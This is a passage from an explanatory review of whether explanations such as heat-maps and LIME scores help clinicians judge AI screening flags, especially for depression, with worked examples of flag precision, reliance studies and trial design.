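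Without AI, the clinicians were 73% accurate. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat-maps and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers also used deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Its heat-maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which are irrelevant to pneumonia.

The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat-maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points of extra harm to 7.2 points of benefit), so the heat-maps may have helped a little but did not restore the lost accuracy. Many clinicians still followed the model when the heat-maps gave them a visible clue that it was relying on the wrong part of the input.

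A biased text classifier might be harder to detect than a biased chest X-ray classifier. Clinicians can see that a highlighted collarbone is outside the lungs, but a highlighted "hopeless" looks relevant even if the client was talking about a relative.

### Results from other experiments

Other experiments also compared predictions alone with predictions plus explanations:

| Participants and task | Accuracy with prediction | Accuracy with explanation added |
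|---|---|---|
| 76 dermatologists diagnosing melanoma | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| People answering difficult questions | 49.8% | 48.8% |

The improvement among dermatologists, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, was statistically significant, although 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations and 34 did better. The neurosurgeons' gain, cited in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, was not significant. They were 82.5% accurate without AI, and most of their improvement came from the prediction itself.

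The last row comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). Its participants answered first alone, then with the AI's answer, and finally with an explanation. The explanation increased their confidence but not their accuracy. In a clinic, someone who becomes more confident this way could be less likely to ask a colleague or interview the client again.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people follow AI predictions more often, and much of the increase occurred when the predictions were wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, so an experiment that recorded only accuracy would have missed this effect.

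Some favourable results don't settle whether explanations help, because of how the studies were designed. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found that doctors were most accurate when AI advice came with marks on the image, but all the advice was correct. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the AI support helped, but participants detected 60% to 62% of cases whether the advice came with feature contributions, similar examples or information about the AI's performance.

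Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of medical professionals. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues is one of the six that found no difference.

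Three studies in the review found that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, explanations of wrong advice reduced trust, which is what a safety check should do. The explanation's design and the user's expertise may both matter, but the studies differ too much to isolate the cause.

Little of the evidence in the review concerns mental health screening. Only one study specifically recruited mental health professionals, although psychiatrists may have been among the doctors in others. Most of the studies used images or video, and only two took place in real clinics.

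### Which flags are correct

The Korean counselling classifier by Choi and colleagues shows what a clinician would need from an explanation. For depression, it flagged 445 of 484 positive sessions (91.9% sensitivity) and left 1,116 of 1,177 negative sessions unflagged (94.8% specificity), so 88% of its flags were correct.

As with the flags for addiction, that share depends on how common the condition is. If $s$ is the sensitivity, $c$ the specificity and $p$ the prevalence, the share of flags that are correct is

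$$\frac{sp}{sp+(1-c)(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a service screens 1,000 clients, of whom 5%, or 50, are depressed. The classifier flags about 46 of them and misses four. It also flags about 49 of the 950 others, so only 48% of the flags are correct. At a prevalence of 10%, 66% of the flags are correct, and at 2%, 27% are.

This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new population, but they may not. Many of the negative sessions in the Korean data involved anxiety or substance use, which may be harder to distinguish from depression than good health is. Depressed clients in a screening programme may also have milder symptoms than those in counselling. "Correct" in this example means only that a flag agrees with the psychologists' labels.

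An explanation helps with these 95 flags if it leads clinicians to keep the correct ones and dismiss the false ones. Suppose a clinician keeps a share $a$ of the correct flags and a share $b$ of the false ones. The ratio of correct to false flags then changes from 46:49 to

$$\frac{46}{49}\times\frac{a}{b}.$$

If the explanation makes every flag more convincing and raises $a$ and $b$ by the same proportion, the clinician agrees with the classifier more often, but the mix of flags they accept does not improve.

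The next table uses invented values for $a$ and $b$. In the last column, missing a depressed client counts as nine times as bad as an unnecessary assessment, as in an earlier example. That column leaves out the four clients the classifier missed, because reviewing flags cannot find them.

| How the service handles the flags | Depressed clients kept | Other clients kept | Share correct | Total cost |
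|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess everyone flagged | 46 | 49 | 48% | 49 |
| Clinician reviews the transcript ($a$ = 90%, $b$ = 40%) | 41 | 20 | 68% | 61 |
| Review with a persuasive explanation ($a$ = 95%, $b$ = 70%) | 44 | 34 | 56% | 55 |
| Review with an informative explanation ($a$ = 95%, $b$ = 20%) | 44 | 10 | 82% | 31 |

Reviewing the transcript without an explanation makes a larger share of the remaining flags correct, but it is worse overall than assessing everyone flagged because it misses about five depressed clients. With the weights used here for missed cases and unnecessary assessments, dismissing flags is worthwhile only if the clinician dismisses more than nine false flags for every correct one. Few explanations are likely to support such accurate dismissals. It would be safer to use explanations to decide whom to call first, while still assessing everyone flagged.

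An informative explanation must also look different for correct and false flags. If "hopeless" has the highest score in both, the clinician cannot use the score to tell them apart. The clinician may still discover a false flag by reading that the client felt hopeless last year but has not since March. That information comes from the sentence, which the clinician could have read without the heat-map.

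### Evidence that an explanation helps

The most direct test would randomly assign clinicians to review transcripts with either the prediction alone or the prediction and an explanation. Both groups could read the full transcript, as they could in practice. An independent diagnostic interview would determine which flags were correct, and the mix of correct and false flags would reflect the expected prevalence.

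The experiment would have to report both over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI, lists both separately from trust. For screening, the useful result would be that clinicians accept a smaller share of false flags without accepting a smaller share of correct ones.

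A third group could receive false explanations to test whether the content matters. Jacobs and colleagues included a placebo for a similar reason. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffles the features and their scores in ten cases without telling the doctors. If clinicians did equally well with real and shuffled explanations, any benefit would have come from seeing an explanation, not from its content.

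Such a trial would need about 385 judgements of false flags in each group to detect a fall from 50% to 40% in the share that clinicians accept, at 80% power and a 5% significance level. In practice it would need more, because judgements by the same clinician tend to be similar. An interview study with five psychologists cannot answer this question, but it can help design the display.

Unflagged clients need separate attention, because a service that explains only its flags doesn't help clinicians find the depressed clients it misses. In the example, four of the roughly 905 unflagged clients are depressed. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged transcripts would show how often the service misses depressed clients.

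### How much faithfulness each use requires

Developers can use an imperfect explanation to look for faults in a classifier, because they can check each suspicion by removing the highlighted words and rerunning it. *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification* used LIME to examine a classifier of hospital safety reports. The classifier correctly assigned one report to the equipment category, but LIME gave high scores to "our", "handle" and "or". The paper describes these words as irrelevant, although "handle" could refer to part of a device.

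If LIME is wrong, the developer loses some time. Treating a sensible-looking heat-map as proof that the classifier has no faults is more dangerous, because LIME may have missed one.

Directing a clinician to a passage requires more care because the clinician may skip the rest. *Affective and Cognitive Distortions-Aided Suicide Risk Prediction for Long-Form Speech* used attention weights to select five fragments from each of five calls to a psychological support hotline. An expert found that the fragments generally contained meaningful signs of risk, such as hopelessness or suicidal thoughts. This is encouraging, but the evaluation covered only five calls and did not compare the fragments with ones chosen at random or by a simple keyword search.

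For this use, a passage can be valuable even if it did not influence the classifier, because the clinician can read it and judge its meaning directly. The selection should find important passages that the clinician would otherwise miss, without leading the clinician to overlook others. A service could test both by asking some clinicians to read whole transcripts and others to start with the selected passages.

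Clinicians need the strongest evidence when they justify a decision to a client. Telling a client "The system flagged you because you said you felt hopeless" makes a claim about what caused this prediction. Before a clinician could say this, someone would at least have to rerun the classifier without the client's sentence about feeling hopeless.

A clinician can avoid that claim by saying, "You mentioned feeling hopeless, and I'd like to ask how you are now." This gives the client a reason for the conversation that the clinician can defend without knowing how the classifier works. It does not fully answer a client who asks why the system selected them.

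In *From Explainability to Action*, Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025) point out that clinicians, patients and regulators need different kinds of explanation. They propose using a language model to translate SHAP or LIME scores into clear language for each group. They report no experimental results for this system, and they treat the original scores as technically faithful, an assumption that the tests on recurrent networks do not support in general. A translation may be easier to understand than a heat-map, but it cannot correct a score that misrepresents the classifier.

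### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI software used in healthcare. According to the University of Michigan, the agency asks developers in its guidance to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review the reasoning behind its output. Such guidance is not legally binding. This approach relies on clinicians being able to use what they see to catch mistakes, but in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, seeing the biased model's heat-maps did not restore most of the accuracy that clinicians had lost. A developer who follows the guidance would therefore still need to test whether clinicians can recognise false flags.
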